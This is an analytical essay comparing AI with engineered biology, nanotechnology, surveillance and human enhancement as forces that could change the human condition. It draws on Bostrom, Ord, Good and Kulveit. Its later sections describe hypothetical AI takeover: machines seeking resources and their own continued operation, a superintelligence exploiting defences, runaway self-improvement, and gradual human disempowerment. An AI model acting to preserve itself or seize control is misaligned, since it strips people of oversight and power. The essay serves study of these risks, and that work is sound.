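# Technologies that could change the human condition: AI compared with engineered biology, nanotechnology, surveillance and human enhancement

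## What the question asks

Macrostrategy is the study of how present actions may shape humanity's long-term future. It includes the study of technologies that could one day change how long people live, how many of them there are, how well they think and who governs them. Artificial intelligence now gets most of the attention, but researchers have also written at length about engineered viruses, machines that would assemble goods molecule by molecule, mass surveillance, and ways to raise human abilities above their natural range. How AI ranks against those four is an open question, and the answer affects which technologies a small number of people spend their careers on.

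Few people work in this field. 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research*, a guide from a careers-advice organisation, estimates that probably only dozens do dedicated macrostrategy work relevant to AI, and says the field has no single agreed name. EA Forum's *Macrostrategy*, a reference page of the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good), credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with pioneering it. He did much of that work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which ran from 2005 to 2024. The institute's *Macrostrategy Research Group* listed superintelligence and the ethics of human enhancement among the group's subjects. Interest has since narrowed towards AI. 80,000 Hours steers newcomers towards it, but says in a note that macrostrategy researchers should ask whether so much focus on AI is right.

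### The human condition, and what would count as leaving it

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) describes the human condition by its basic parameters, among them the size of the world population, life expectancy, education, material standards of living, and the nature of work, health care and war. He doesn't give a one-line definition, and he allows that people can reasonably disagree about which features are fundamental. In short, the human condition is the set of basic features of human life: lifespan, numbers, mental capacity, material wealth, and who or what holds power. Bostrom mentions power only in passing, as "governance", but surveillance can't be compared with the other technologies without it.

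These features have already moved a long way. By Bostrom's figures about 5 million people were alive 10,000 years ago and more than 6.6 billion when he wrote, with an average life expectancy of 67 years, perhaps three times that of our Pleistocene ancestors. All of this still falls inside what he calls the human condition. To leave it, humanity would have to reach a *posthuman condition*, which has at least one of these characteristics:

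- a population greater than 1 trillion persons
- a life expectancy greater than 500 years
- cognitive capacities more than two standard deviations above the current human maximum, in a large fraction of the population
- near-complete control over sensory input, for the majority of people most of the time
- psychological suffering so reduced that it occurs only rarely
- any change comparable in magnitude or profundity to one of the above

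The thresholds are high. A trillion people is about 150 times the population of 2007, and 500 years is more than seven times the life expectancy Bostrom quotes. The third item is measured from the current maximum rather than the average, so a population in which everyone matched the most able person now alive would still fall short.

Bostrom uses "posthuman" to mean a level of technological or economic development that brings radical change, whether through biological enhancement or something else, though other writers use the word for people with altered bodies. A population of a trillion people with unaltered genes would qualify. So would a population that spent most of its time in virtual reality good enough to give it control over nearly everything it saw and heard. A gene therapy that doubled life expectancy to 134 would not meet the life-expectancy criterion, so by that measure its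 recipients would still be living in the human condition. Bostrom does not use the term as praise, and he warns that a higher level of technological development is not necessarily better.

Bostrom concedes that his definition is vague and arbitrary. The sixth item, the catch-all, is the weakest part because somebody has to judge which changes are comparable to the first five. Surveillance meets none of those five criteria, which leave out political power altogether. Yet Bostrom wonders whether a global surveillance system that steered human development along a fixed path would itself change life enough to count as posthuman. If so, surveillance might qualify under the catch-all as strongly as any other technology.

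### Existential and global catastrophe

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Car theft, for example, is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal. It is the risk of an existential catastrophe, an outcome that would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Such a catastrophe can happen without extinction, and Bostrom's example in the later essay is a sufficiently horrible global tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. He also allows that *Homo sapiens* could disappear without an existential catastrophe if new forms of intelligent life carried on what people valued.

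A global catastrophe is worldwide damage on a vast scale from which recovery remains possible. Bostrom suggests that an all-out nuclear war between Russia and the United States might be one, since it would be unlikely to kill everybody. According to Baum's (2009) review, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) puts the lower limit at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. At the other extreme, Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at the Oxford institute, says in Unnatural Selection's interview *Neurotech* that losing 99% of humanity would be horrible but not existential, because the survivors could recover.

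Congress defines existential risk more narrowly than Bostrom does. A 2022 provision in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* limits the term to the potential for human extinction. An unending tyranny would therefore not count as an existential risk, though it could still be a global catastrophic risk, which the provision defines as the risk of events that significantly harm civilisation or set it back at the global scale. Anyone who ranks surveillance by the statutory wording will, because of the definition alone, place it lower than Bostrom would.

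Bostrom's broader wording also has a problem, because "potential" implies a value judgement. In 2002 he classed it as an existential disaster if human life continues but humankind never develops into posthumanity. A peaceful world that renounced such development for ever would seem to qualify. Somebody who thinks human life is good roughly as it stands has little reason to call that a catastrophe. The 2009 essay improves on this by referring to lost potential for *desirable* development, but it leaves open who decides what is desirable. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, examines other questions that a definition has to settle, such as whether to measure the loss in potential or in expected value (the value of each possible future, weighted by its probability).

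### Five candidates of different kinds

AI matters here mainly because it could lead to superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best human minds in practically all intellectual work. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that the actions of such machines could determine whether humanity survives and what its future is like.

Engineered biology is the deliberate redesign of living things. One of its worst possible products is a virus as contagious as influenza and as lethal as HIV. Scientists use the same skills to make vaccines, diagnostic tests and antiviral drugs.

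Molecular nanotechnology, also called atomically precise manufacturing, is a proposed way of making products with machines that place molecules with atomic precision. Bostrom thought it might lead to weapons far more destructive than thermonuclear bombs, but noted that years of theoretical work had produced no consensus on whether it was feasible.

Surveillance includes recording, biometrics and data mining, which make it easier to track where people go, whom they meet and what they do. It matters in the long term mainly because it could contribute to lock-in, a state in which one set of institutions or values becomes so stable that later generations cannot change it.

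Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise human capacities above their normal range rather than to treat illness. Its goals include longer healthy life, sharper thinking and control over one's moods.

This list is odd because its items are different kinds of things. AI and nanotechnology are technologies. Engineered biology often appears on it as biosecurity, which is protection against a danger. Surveillance is a use of cameras, databases and software, and enhancement is an aim that drugs, genes or implants might serve. Older lists are also mixed. *Global Catastrophic Risks* puts totalitarianism, a form of government, next to advanced nanotechnology.

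These categories overlap, so it is easy to count the same thing twice. Facial recognition software, for example, belongs to both AI and surveillance. Bostrom reports that Eric Drexler, a leading theorist of molecular nanotechnology, worried less about nanotechnological weapons causing extinction than about tools that would let governments or others control and oppress populations, so a central fear about nanotechnology is about political control. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge counted biological improvement of the human intellect among the routes to superintelligence, so a successful enhancement programme might produce the result that most people attribute to AI.

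More biosecurity is good almost by definition, but more AI may or may not be. A fair comparison would therefore match biosecurity with work on making AI safe, and engineered pathogens with dangerous AI.

### How much change, and how much danger

People often confuse how much a technology could change human life with how dangerous it is. This does little harm when the subject is superintelligence, which may be both transformative and very dangerous, but it is misleading for enhancement and engineered pathogens, where the amount of change and the amount of danger can differ.

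A person's risk of death normally rises with age. Bostrom calculates that if medicine could hold it at the level of a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about a thousand years. With a constant yearly risk of death *h*, average remaining life is roughly 1/*h* years, so a thousand years corresponds to a risk of about one in a thousand, and the posthuman threshold of 500 years to a risk of one in 500. Control over ageing could thus be enough to bring about a posthuman condition, without putting the species at risk of extinction at any step. It might still cause other harms. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama has argued that direct modification of human nature could undermine the foundations of liberal democracy, which would be a serious loss, though far smaller than the harm from a doomsday virus.

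A pandemic could kill most people without meeting any of the first five posthuman criteria. Bostrom imagines a pathogen that kills everyone it infects, but some groups quarantine themselves in time and 5% of the world's people survive. Out of 6.6 billion, that would leave about 330 million, more than the roughly 200 million alive in the year 1. Bostrom classes such an event, though horrific, as a potentially recoverable setback. If the quarantine failed, humanity would be extinct and there would be no human condition at all.

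Either engineered pathogens or human enhancement can reasonably rank higher, depending on the question. A funder trying to prevent catastrophe has good reason to put engineered pathogens far above enhancement. Someone asking how life in 2300 might differ from life now would probably put enhancement above pathogens.

### The points of comparison

This report compares the technologies on five separate points: how large a change each could bring, how likely that change is and when it might come, whether it could be reversed, how much it depends on other technologies, and what anyone can do about it. The first three points cover danger, which is a large change for the worse, weighted by its likelihood. A danger is existential when nobody can reverse the change.

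Bostrom's six criteria give a rough scale for the size of a change. Likelihood and date belong together because people who doubt a technology often leave unclear whether they think it will never be feasible or will merely take a long time. Bostrom asks sceptics which they mean, and presses them with intervals of 50, 200 and 10,000 years. The distinction matters a good deal if he is right in his technological completion conjecture, that humanity will obtain every important capability that possible technology allows so long as research does not effectively cease. Forecast dates, however, have been unreliable. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good expected a machine that surpassed all human intellect before 2000. In 1993 Vinge expected superhuman intelligence before 2023. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil named a date around 2045 for a more gradual transformation, driven by accelerating progress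 across many technologies. Bostrom observed that the expected date had receded by roughly one year per year, which is evidence about old forecasts but little evidence about the machines that exist now.

Cases that look alike at the start can differ in whether they are reversible. Bostrom classes a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as an endurable risk for humanity as a whole, but the same regime could be an existential catastrophe if it never ended. The significance of surveillance therefore depends almost entirely on how long the resulting order would last. Good changes can be reversible too, since a civilisation might reach a posthuman condition and later fall back into a human one.

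Uploading, the proposed transfer of a human mind to a computer, would depend on several other technologies. It would need microscopes that could scan a brain in fine detail, software to reconstruct the network of neurons from the scans, models of how each type of neuron behaves, and a computer powerful enough to run the complete simulation. Better scanners and faster computers could make up for a poorer understanding of the brain, or vice versa. Progress in one field can therefore hasten a result that seems to belong to another, so a forecast for any single technology is partly a forecast for related technologies.

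Other things equal, Bostrom treats a risk as more serious if human action can make it significantly more or less likely. Opportunities for action differ widely between technologies. Nuclear weapons need rare radioactive isotopes and large plants that inspectors can identify. Bostrom expected destructive nanotechnology to need neither, and he thought it would be easier to build than any effective defence against it.

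## Is technology the main way the human condition changes?

Ranking AI against engineered biology or nanotechnology matters most if technology is where the largest changes will come from. Bostrom thinks it is. He doesn't number his premises in *The Future of Humanity*, but his reasoning comes down to four steps:

1. Most differences between modern lives and those of hunter-gatherers are ultimately tied to technology.
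2. As long as research continues, humanity will eventually obtain every important capability that technology could provide (the technological completion conjecture).
3. The human condition is a narrow band among all the possible levels of development.
4. Over a long enough period, therefore, humanity will probably leave that band.

Humanity could leave the band by dying out as well as by reaching a posthuman condition, so this isn't an optimistic argument.

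Bostrom explains the conjecture by picturing the possible capabilities as a large box and research effort as sand. Where people pour the sand decides where the first piles form, but if they keep pouring, the whole box fills. Funding can therefore speed up one capability and delay another. People still develop the neglected one eventually, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and understanding have made it so easy that it takes very little effort. He doesn't claim that anybody will use a capability once it exists.

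The last step depends on small chances adding up. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 1% chance of leaving the band in any given century. The chance that it is still inside after *n* centuries is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% after 10,000 years and less than 1 in 20,000 after 100,000 years. Bostrom notes an exception, which is that the chance per period might shrink towards zero fast enough. If the 1% halved every century, the chances for all future centuries would add up to only 2%, and humanity would probably never leave. So the conclusion holds only if no arrangement of human affairs becomes more and more stable as it ages.

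### Four families of futures

Bostrom sorts long-run futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. Extinction is the normal fate of a species, since an estimated 99.9% of all species that ever lived are extinct. Posthumanity could arrive gradually or in an abrupt burst of growth. The probability that humanity has at some point either gone extinct or become posthuman can only rise with time.

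Recurrent collapse means civilisation falls, recovers and falls again, without end. Societies have collapsed before. The archaeologist Joseph Tainter argued that they add bureaucracy, armies and infrastructure to secure their supplies until the extra complexity uses more resources than it brings in. But every known collapse has been local, and other societies carried on. For the pattern to be global and permanent, its cause would have to bring down every advanced civilisation, including those that foresaw it, yet never kill everyone. Bostrom doubts that such a fine balance could last long.

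In a plateau, technology permanently stops advancing at a level below the posthuman. It is hard to believe that this has just happened. Bostrom calculates that if the world economy kept growing at the pace of the half-century before he wrote, it would be seven times larger by 2050 and almost 50 times larger by 2100. A plateau somewhat above the present level is easier to believe, but something would have to cause it. The laws of physics appear to allow a posthuman condition, and ordinary difficulty would only delay progress, because people can complete a long series of feasible steps given enough time.

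The difficulty would have to be that every route required huge, error-intolerant systems that nobody could build by trial and error or test in parts. The sociologist Charles Perrow made a related point about accidents, that safety mechanisms add complexity, which creates new ways to fail. Even so, such a barrier would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI alike. This is a strong reply to sceptics, who are wrong if even one route works, but it doesn't help us predict which one will.

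### How well the premises hold up

The premise about hunter-gatherers is partly true by definition. Bostrom uses "technology" for all the practically useful information that people can pass on through culture. In his terms, a tractor is a technological artefact, and the technology is the knowledge of how to make one. Language, double-entry bookkeeping and *Robert's Rules of Order*, a manual for running meetings, all count as technology. North and South Korea were one country until 1945 and now have very different incomes. Most people would attribute much of that gap to institutions, and this definition counts that as a difference in technology. The definition excludes little besides genes, natural events, and customs or values that serve no practical purpose.

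If technology means only machines, drugs, materials and the like, the claim that it is the main way the human condition changes becomes substantive but less well supported. The human population did grow fastest after the Industrial Revolution, from one billion in 1835 to 6.6 billion in 2007. But Bostrom's list of what transformed people's mental lives includes language, literacy, urbanisation and the division of labour as well as industry and the media. AI, pathogens, nanotechnology and the other subjects of this report are technologies in the narrow sense, or uses of them, so the importance of bookkeeping, a technology only in the broad sense, is not evidence that they are important.

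Bostrom says the completion conjecture could be false in two ways. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that people never achieve it, however long they try. Or some capability might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though other research continues. The conjecture could also be true but irrelevant, because research might cease. He offers no proof against any of these possibilities. The conjecture is plausible because it sets no time limit, but that also limits its use, since a capability that arrives in 9,000 years satisfies it as well as one that arrives in ten.

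Bostrom draws the narrow band in a diagram that he calls a mere schematic, and how narrow it looks depends on the thresholds he chose. World population has already grown more than a thousandfold within the band, and it would leave the band if it grew another 150-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, population has covered more than half the distance to the upper limit, which makes the band look rather wide. The band looks narrow only compared with what he thinks future technology might allow, such as minds that run on computers and can be copied in minutes. Someone who doubts those possibilities has no strong reason to accept that the band is narrow.

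### Could humanity choose to stop?

People might decide that technology had gone far enough. Bostrom sets four conditions for such a halt to produce a plateau. Enough people would have to turn against technological development, which now seems unstoppable. The halt would have to bind every country and every underground movement. It would have to last for tens of thousands of years or more. And it would have to be achieved without methods that would themselves create a posthuman condition, as worldwide mind control or all-seeing surveillance might.

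Requiring a halt to be permanent is strict but fair, because a halt of 500 years is only a pause on this timescale. The condition about means is more questionable. The catch-all item in the definition of "posthuman" makes it too easy to count a regime as posthuman just because it successfully stopped development. A world that stopped would then support the claim that humanity leaves the human condition, even though it looks like the clearest counterexample.

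Stopping one technology is much easier than stopping all of them. A permanent ban could make the conjecture fail in the way Bostrom describes, with a possible technology left undeveloped while other research continued, but only if no other technology supplied the same capability. A ban on superintelligent machines, for example, would still allow the biological improvement of the human intellect. A temporary ban is compatible with everything Bostrom says, and it could still matter a great deal, because he accepts that the order in which technologies arrive may affect the result.

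### Natural hazards

Natural disasters, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption, could also end the human condition. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimate how likely this is from the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years. They assume a constant yearly extinction rate *μ*, so the probability of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*), and then ask which rates would make surviving this long very improbable. They use this method rather than adding up known hazards because any list of hazards might omit some.

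| Record of survival | Chance of such a record at the bounding rate | Yearly risk of extinction at most | Equivalent per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*) | 1 in a million | about 1 in 14,000 | about 1 in 140 |
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*) | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 87,000 | about 1 in 870 |
| 2 million years (genus *Homo*) | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 870,000 | about 1 in 8,700 |

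The 1-in-14,000 figure is close to certain. The others are less certain because a 1-in-10 coincidence is not very rare, and the lowest one also assumes that modern humans have the same extinction rate as their whole genus.

Survivorship bias may make this record look better than it should, because only a species that has survived can do the calculation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with four models of how long a species takes to become capable of science. In the simplest model, where that happens through a single chance step, the bias weakens the strictest bound by a factor of only about 1.2 and the other bounds by less than 2. If the extinction rate were high, most of the few species that survived long enough to develop science would have done so quickly, and would therefore have a short history. The bias becomes serious only if science could not have developed much earlier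 than it did. The researchers find that implausible, partly because some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

The bounds also fit other evidence, such as the extinction rates of mammals and the 1.7 million years that *Homo erectus* lasted. Some supervolcanic eruptions may recur about every 17,000 years, but humans survived the most severe one of the past two million years, which happened 74,000 years ago.

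So natural extinction is unlikely to rival technology as a source of change in the human condition over the next few centuries. Over 100,000 years, though, even the lowest figure in the table allows a risk of about 11%. The method also leaves out hazards that have increased, which is an important gap. For example, air travel could spread a natural disease that would once have died out locally. However, for natural disease to pose a yearly extinction risk above 1 in 1,000, modern conditions would need to have multiplied the danger by at least 14, or by 870 on the most optimistic bound.

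### Climate change

Bostrom plays down climate change by comparing it with economic growth. The *Stern Review*, a report for the British government that some critics thought too pessimistic, estimated that unchecked warming would do as much harm as a permanent cut of 5 to 20% in consumption per person. During the twentieth century, world output per person grew to about 9.6 times its starting level. If this century repeated that growth and warming took away 20%, people would still be about 7.7 times as rich at the end of the century as at the start. Bostrom accepts that the loss would be huge in absolute terms, but expects other influences on growth to have a much larger effect.

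His comparison takes a central estimate of economic damage and assumes that growth continues despite it. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) dispute both assumptions in *Climate Endgame*. They point out that climate change played a part in all five of the great mass extinctions and in the collapse or transformation of many past societies. It could also set off wars and epidemics, cause several systems to fail at once, or leave the world unable to recover from some other disaster. They cite a study of the four main maize-producing regions in which the yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of production rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. If emissions and population growth follow a medium-high path, about 2 billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with 30 million now.

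Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agree that such outcomes deserve study, but they think science and public debate already give catastrophic scenarios too much prominence, especially the very high emissions pathway RCP8.5. In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp and colleagues maintain that the risks are neglected, plausible and safe to study. Both sides may be right, since researchers can overuse an extreme emissions pathway while doing little work on how crop failures lead to state collapse.

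*Climate Endgame* is mainly a research agenda and doesn't estimate the probability of human extinction. Its most useful challenge to Bostrom is that a nuclear war on a much hotter planet might cause a collapse that people survive but can never rebuild from, a kind of collapse he finds hard to imagine. Modern warming is a by-product of industrial technology, so it is hardly evidence that technology isn't the main cause of change, even though it competes with AI for attention and money.

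### Falling population and drifting culture

A low birth rate is a better example of a non-technological change to the human condition. *After the Spike* (2025), by the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, argues that world population will peak within decades and then fall, and that nothing will automatically stop the decline. If women have 1.6 children on average, each generation is about three-quarters the size of the one before it. At that rate, 10 billion people would become about 700 million after ten generations, or roughly 300 years.

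A world of 700 million people would still be well within the human condition. The larger threat is to the completion conjecture, which assumes that research continues. Spears and Geruso stress that people are the source of new ideas, so a shrinking population would produce fewer of them. This could lead to a plateau that nobody chose and that would need no world government or secret police to maintain. Such a plateau would avoid most of the difficulties Bostrom finds in a deliberate halt. He was working from a forecast of just over 9 billion people in 2050 and didn't consider long population decline as a cause of stagnation.

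The economist Robin Hanson offers a deeper explanation in his recent essays on what he calls cultural drift. There used to be many cultures, and famine, war and conquest eliminated those whose customs served their members badly. The modern world has fewer distinct cultures, they face weaker selection pressure, and their values change faster. Hanson concludes that shared norms are now drifting in directions that don't help societies last, and he regards low fertility as a leading symptom. If he is right, culture is changing human life in a way that falls outside even Bostrom's wide definition of technology, because a harmful norm is not useful information.

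Hanson also gives a reason to think the decline would end. Some religious groups, such as the Amish, maintain high birth rates and live apart from everyone else. A group of one million that doubled every 25 years would pass one billion in 250 years. But children leave such groups, and many populations that once had large families no longer do. The effect also depends on people continuing to do the research. If machines could do it, the number of ideas would no longer be tied to the number of people, and such machines might well arrive before the population has fallen far.

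### Weak institutions

An earthquake is a disaster only where people have put buildings that can collapse in an earthquake zone. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas 2024, first published in 2018) applies this idea from disaster studies to the survival of humanity. It expresses existential risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure. A hazard is the outside source of danger ("what kills us"), and a vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that makes people more likely to succumb ("how we die"). Exposure is the contact between the two.

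The vulnerabilities Liu and colleagues describe are mostly undramatic. Nobody has deployed an asteroid defence, a solar flare could disable centralised electricity grids, and the world depends on a few staple crops. In some places, people distrust the authorities too much to follow advice in an epidemic. Liu and colleagues also worry, as Hanson does, about a global monoculture in practices and ideology. They think a series of small shocks to a weak system might lead to the same end as one spectacular event, but more slowly. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the evidence, cites the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that cities would quickly become uninhabitable if a catastrophe cut off their power and food.

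Nobody has units for vulnerability or exposure, so the formula can help organise the problem but can't produce an estimate. It does offer a good argument for institutions, because a dependable food supply or a competent emergency service reduces the damage from many hazards, while work on one pathogen reduces only one. This advantage disappears for the most extreme hazards. Liu and colleagues accept that robust institutions would make no difference if a physics experiment went wrong and made this part of the universe uninhabitable. Much of the disagreement about how AI compares with other technologies is over whether a hostile superintelligence would be equally overwhelming.

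### The nuclear precedent

Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and less than seven years later the United States destroyed two cities with it. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction. On that assumption, Kennedy's odds imply an extinction risk for 1962 more than four times the highest bound in the table above. Both estimates are guesses. If either was five times too high, the risk would drop to about that bound, still far above the lowest one in the table.

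In 1962, daily life, lifespan and education were in line with earlier trends, but nuclear weapons had changed who could destroy whom, and how quickly. Nothing other than technology has altered humanity's prospects nearly as fast, and this is the best historical evidence for watching new technologies closely. A list of dangers written in 1930 would probably have left out nuclear weapons.

Nuclear weapons made a new kind of catastrophe possible, but institutions did much to determine how likely it was. In the model in *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, a civilisation on high nuclear alert faces a yearly hazard far above the natural extinction rate, but only under arrangements such as centralised command and launch on warning. Liu and colleagues class those arrangements as vulnerabilities that governments maintain on purpose, because a weapon with no chance of going off would deter nobody.

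### What would put another route level with technology

Any test has to use the narrow meaning of technology, because a broad one would count every successful institution as technology. One could then compare societies that have the same tools but different institutions or values. If they differed in lifespan, wealth and the distribution of power as much as societies differ before and after a major invention, there would be no special reason to rank technology first. North and South Korea suggest that the gap in wealth can be very large. But nothing yet matches the worldwide change in lifespan and population since the Industrial Revolution.

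Evidence that population change matters as much as technology would be birth rates that stay below replacement for several generations, including among groups that now have large families, and a slowdown in research that machines do not make up for. For climate, the evidence would be a well-supported mechanism that prevents recovery, or damage large enough to cancel a century of growth. Institutions would matter as much as technology if better ones could greatly reduce the harm from the worst technologies as well as from floods and bank failures. Falling population is the most serious rival to Bostrom's argument because it could stop the research on which the argument depends. However, it is also the slowest of the three, and several of the technologies it might prevent could arrive first.

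## The case for putting AI first

The main reason to rank AI above every other technology is that it might be able to do research, which could also make up for a shrinking population. Vaccines, weapons and brain implants all begin as ideas, so a technology that produced ideas could speed up the development of all of them. How far AI already does this in biology and other fields is a separate question.

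Good set out the argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He still recommended building one, and his paper opens, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

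Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the same idea to argue that AI is dangerous. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, identifies the main premises. Under the orthogonality thesis, a system's intelligence doesn't determine its aims, so a superintelligent machine could have almost any final goal. Under the instrumental convergence thesis, systems with very different final goals would have reason to seek some of the same things along the way, such as resources and continued operation. Bostrom also holds that a superintelligence would be able to control anything on Earth, including people. He concludes that existential catastrophe is a plausible outcome unless people take special care to prevent it.

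The philosopher Toby Ord gives a shorter version in *The Precipice* (2020). Humans control their own future because of their mental abilities, and other species depend on what humans decide. If people build machines with greater mental abilities, they will keep control only if the machines obey them or share their values.

Machines also have practical advantages over brains. A scientist needs decades of training, and her skill is lost when she dies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone with enough computing power can copy an AI system, run it without rest and quickly retrain it for a new task. Copies of one system that matched a good researcher could therefore soon do the work of thousands of researchers. That would make AI unusually important even if no system ever far exceeded human ability.

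People who accept all this have a good reason to rank AI above pathogens. A superintelligence with the wrong aims could study a quarantine plan and look for its weak point, which a virus can't do, so the food stores and emergency services that protect against other disasters might be useless against it. A superintelligence with good aims could help with every other danger.

But the premises are not equally strong. Orthogonality shows that bad aims are possible, but not that developers are likely to produce them. The claim that a superintelligence could take control of everything depends heavily on how fast AI improves, because it is hard to believe unless machines get far ahead of people before people can react.

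### The condition for runaway growth

Bostrom models the speed of improvement with a fraction:

**rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance**

Optimisation power is the effort, weighted by skill, that goes into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply the effort. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to this part of the book, describes a crossover point after which much of the effort comes from the AI itself. From then on, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. Growth in intelligence accelerates if optimisation power rises faster than recalcitrance.

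Bostrom doesn't give units for intelligence, so this example counts progress in doublings of capability. Suppose the first doubling after the crossover takes 12 months, and each doubling also doubles the research effort. If each doubling is 1.6 times as hard as the one before, it takes 1.6 ÷ 2 = 0.8 times as long. If it is 2.5 times as hard, it takes 2.5 ÷ 2 = 1.25 times as long.

| | Difficulty × 1.6 per doubling | Difficulty × 2.5 per doubling |
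|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd doubling | 9.6 months | 15 months |
| 5th doubling | 4.9 months | 29 months |
| 10th doubling | 1.6 months | 89 months |
| All ten together | about 4.5 years | about 33 years |

In the first case, all the doublings together take no more than 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 60 months, so in the model capability becomes infinite within five years. In the second case growth slows, even though the machine does all its own research. Good was therefore wrong to say that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Slowing growth can still add up to a large change, since ten doublings multiply capability by 1,024. The two cases are separated by a difficulty factor of exactly 2, at which every doubling takes a year.

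Bostrom thought a fast or medium takeoff likely, partly because he expected recalcitrance to fall. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* found this weak because the main reasons for expecting low recalcitrance seemed to be "overhangs", stocks of computing power and written knowledge that a capable system could use, but only once. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky frames the issue as one of returns on "cognitive reinvestment" and treats it as an open problem. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) cite a related condition from the philosopher David Chalmers, that people must have built the first such AI by an "extendible" method, one that is easy to improve. Copying a human brain neuron by neuron might not meet this condition, because the builders could succeed without learning how to make anything more intelligent than a brain.

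Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, state the condition in a form that researchers could measure. They start with algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a system of a given ability. They write *Ȧ* for the rate at which *A* improves and *C* for the capability of the AI. An elasticity, *ε*, is the percentage change in one quantity that a 1% change in another causes. With the number of researchers and the supply of computing power fixed, progress accelerates by itself if

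**ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1**

The first term reflects how past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. The product represents the feedback loop that Good had in mind, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The totals for the two cases in the table are about 1.32 and 0.68. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the first term is well below 1, so the feedback loop has to add enough to bring the total up to 1.

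Even a total above 1 might not last. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process almost free, training would still cost about half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary speedup like this a growth spurt. They also warn that an AI might become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the results, without becoming much better at other work. Such a spurt would matter to AI companies, but it wouldn't give a machine the broad superiority that Bostrom and Ord describe.

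### Losing influence a little at a time

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control without an intelligence explosion and without any machine trying to seize power. They note that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

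In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. If AI took over most work, wages would no longer supply most people's income, and firms would have less reason to make what people want. Firms that kept humans in charge of decisions would lose business to firms that didn't. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so early prosperity would not be good evidence that prosperity would last.

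States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments funded by oil revenue tend to depend less on their citizens, and a government funded by taxes from AI companies might too. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders. Automated forces would remove that check and could make it easier for a small group to seize power.

The argument about culture, like Hanson's, starts from the idea that harmful customs used to die out with the communities that followed them. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, an ideology could outlast the people it harmed.

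Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich but have less and less say in what the economy produces or what governments do. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to afford necessities, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues regard a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe even if nobody starves. Such a loss fits Bostrom's definition of the term, but not the one in U.S. law.

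One system could correct another. For example, a government could tax AI profits and share the money out. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would only move the problem from the economy to politics, because citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. That is a serious worry, but people can have political influence without being economically useful. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, yet politicians still compete for their votes. However, most workers have a reason to protect pensions because they expect to retire one day, and an AI system would have no such reason.

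A 2026 critique, *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that gradual scenarios assume AI advances without interruption while people lose influence. A process that takes decades leaves plenty of time for wars, shortages or a political backlash to interrupt it. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes incentives but gives no dates or probabilities, so it makes a good case that the danger exists but a weaker one that it is likely.

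The paper matters to the ranking mainly because it makes the case for putting AI first less dependent on runaway growth. The danger it describes could arise even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

### AI as normal technology

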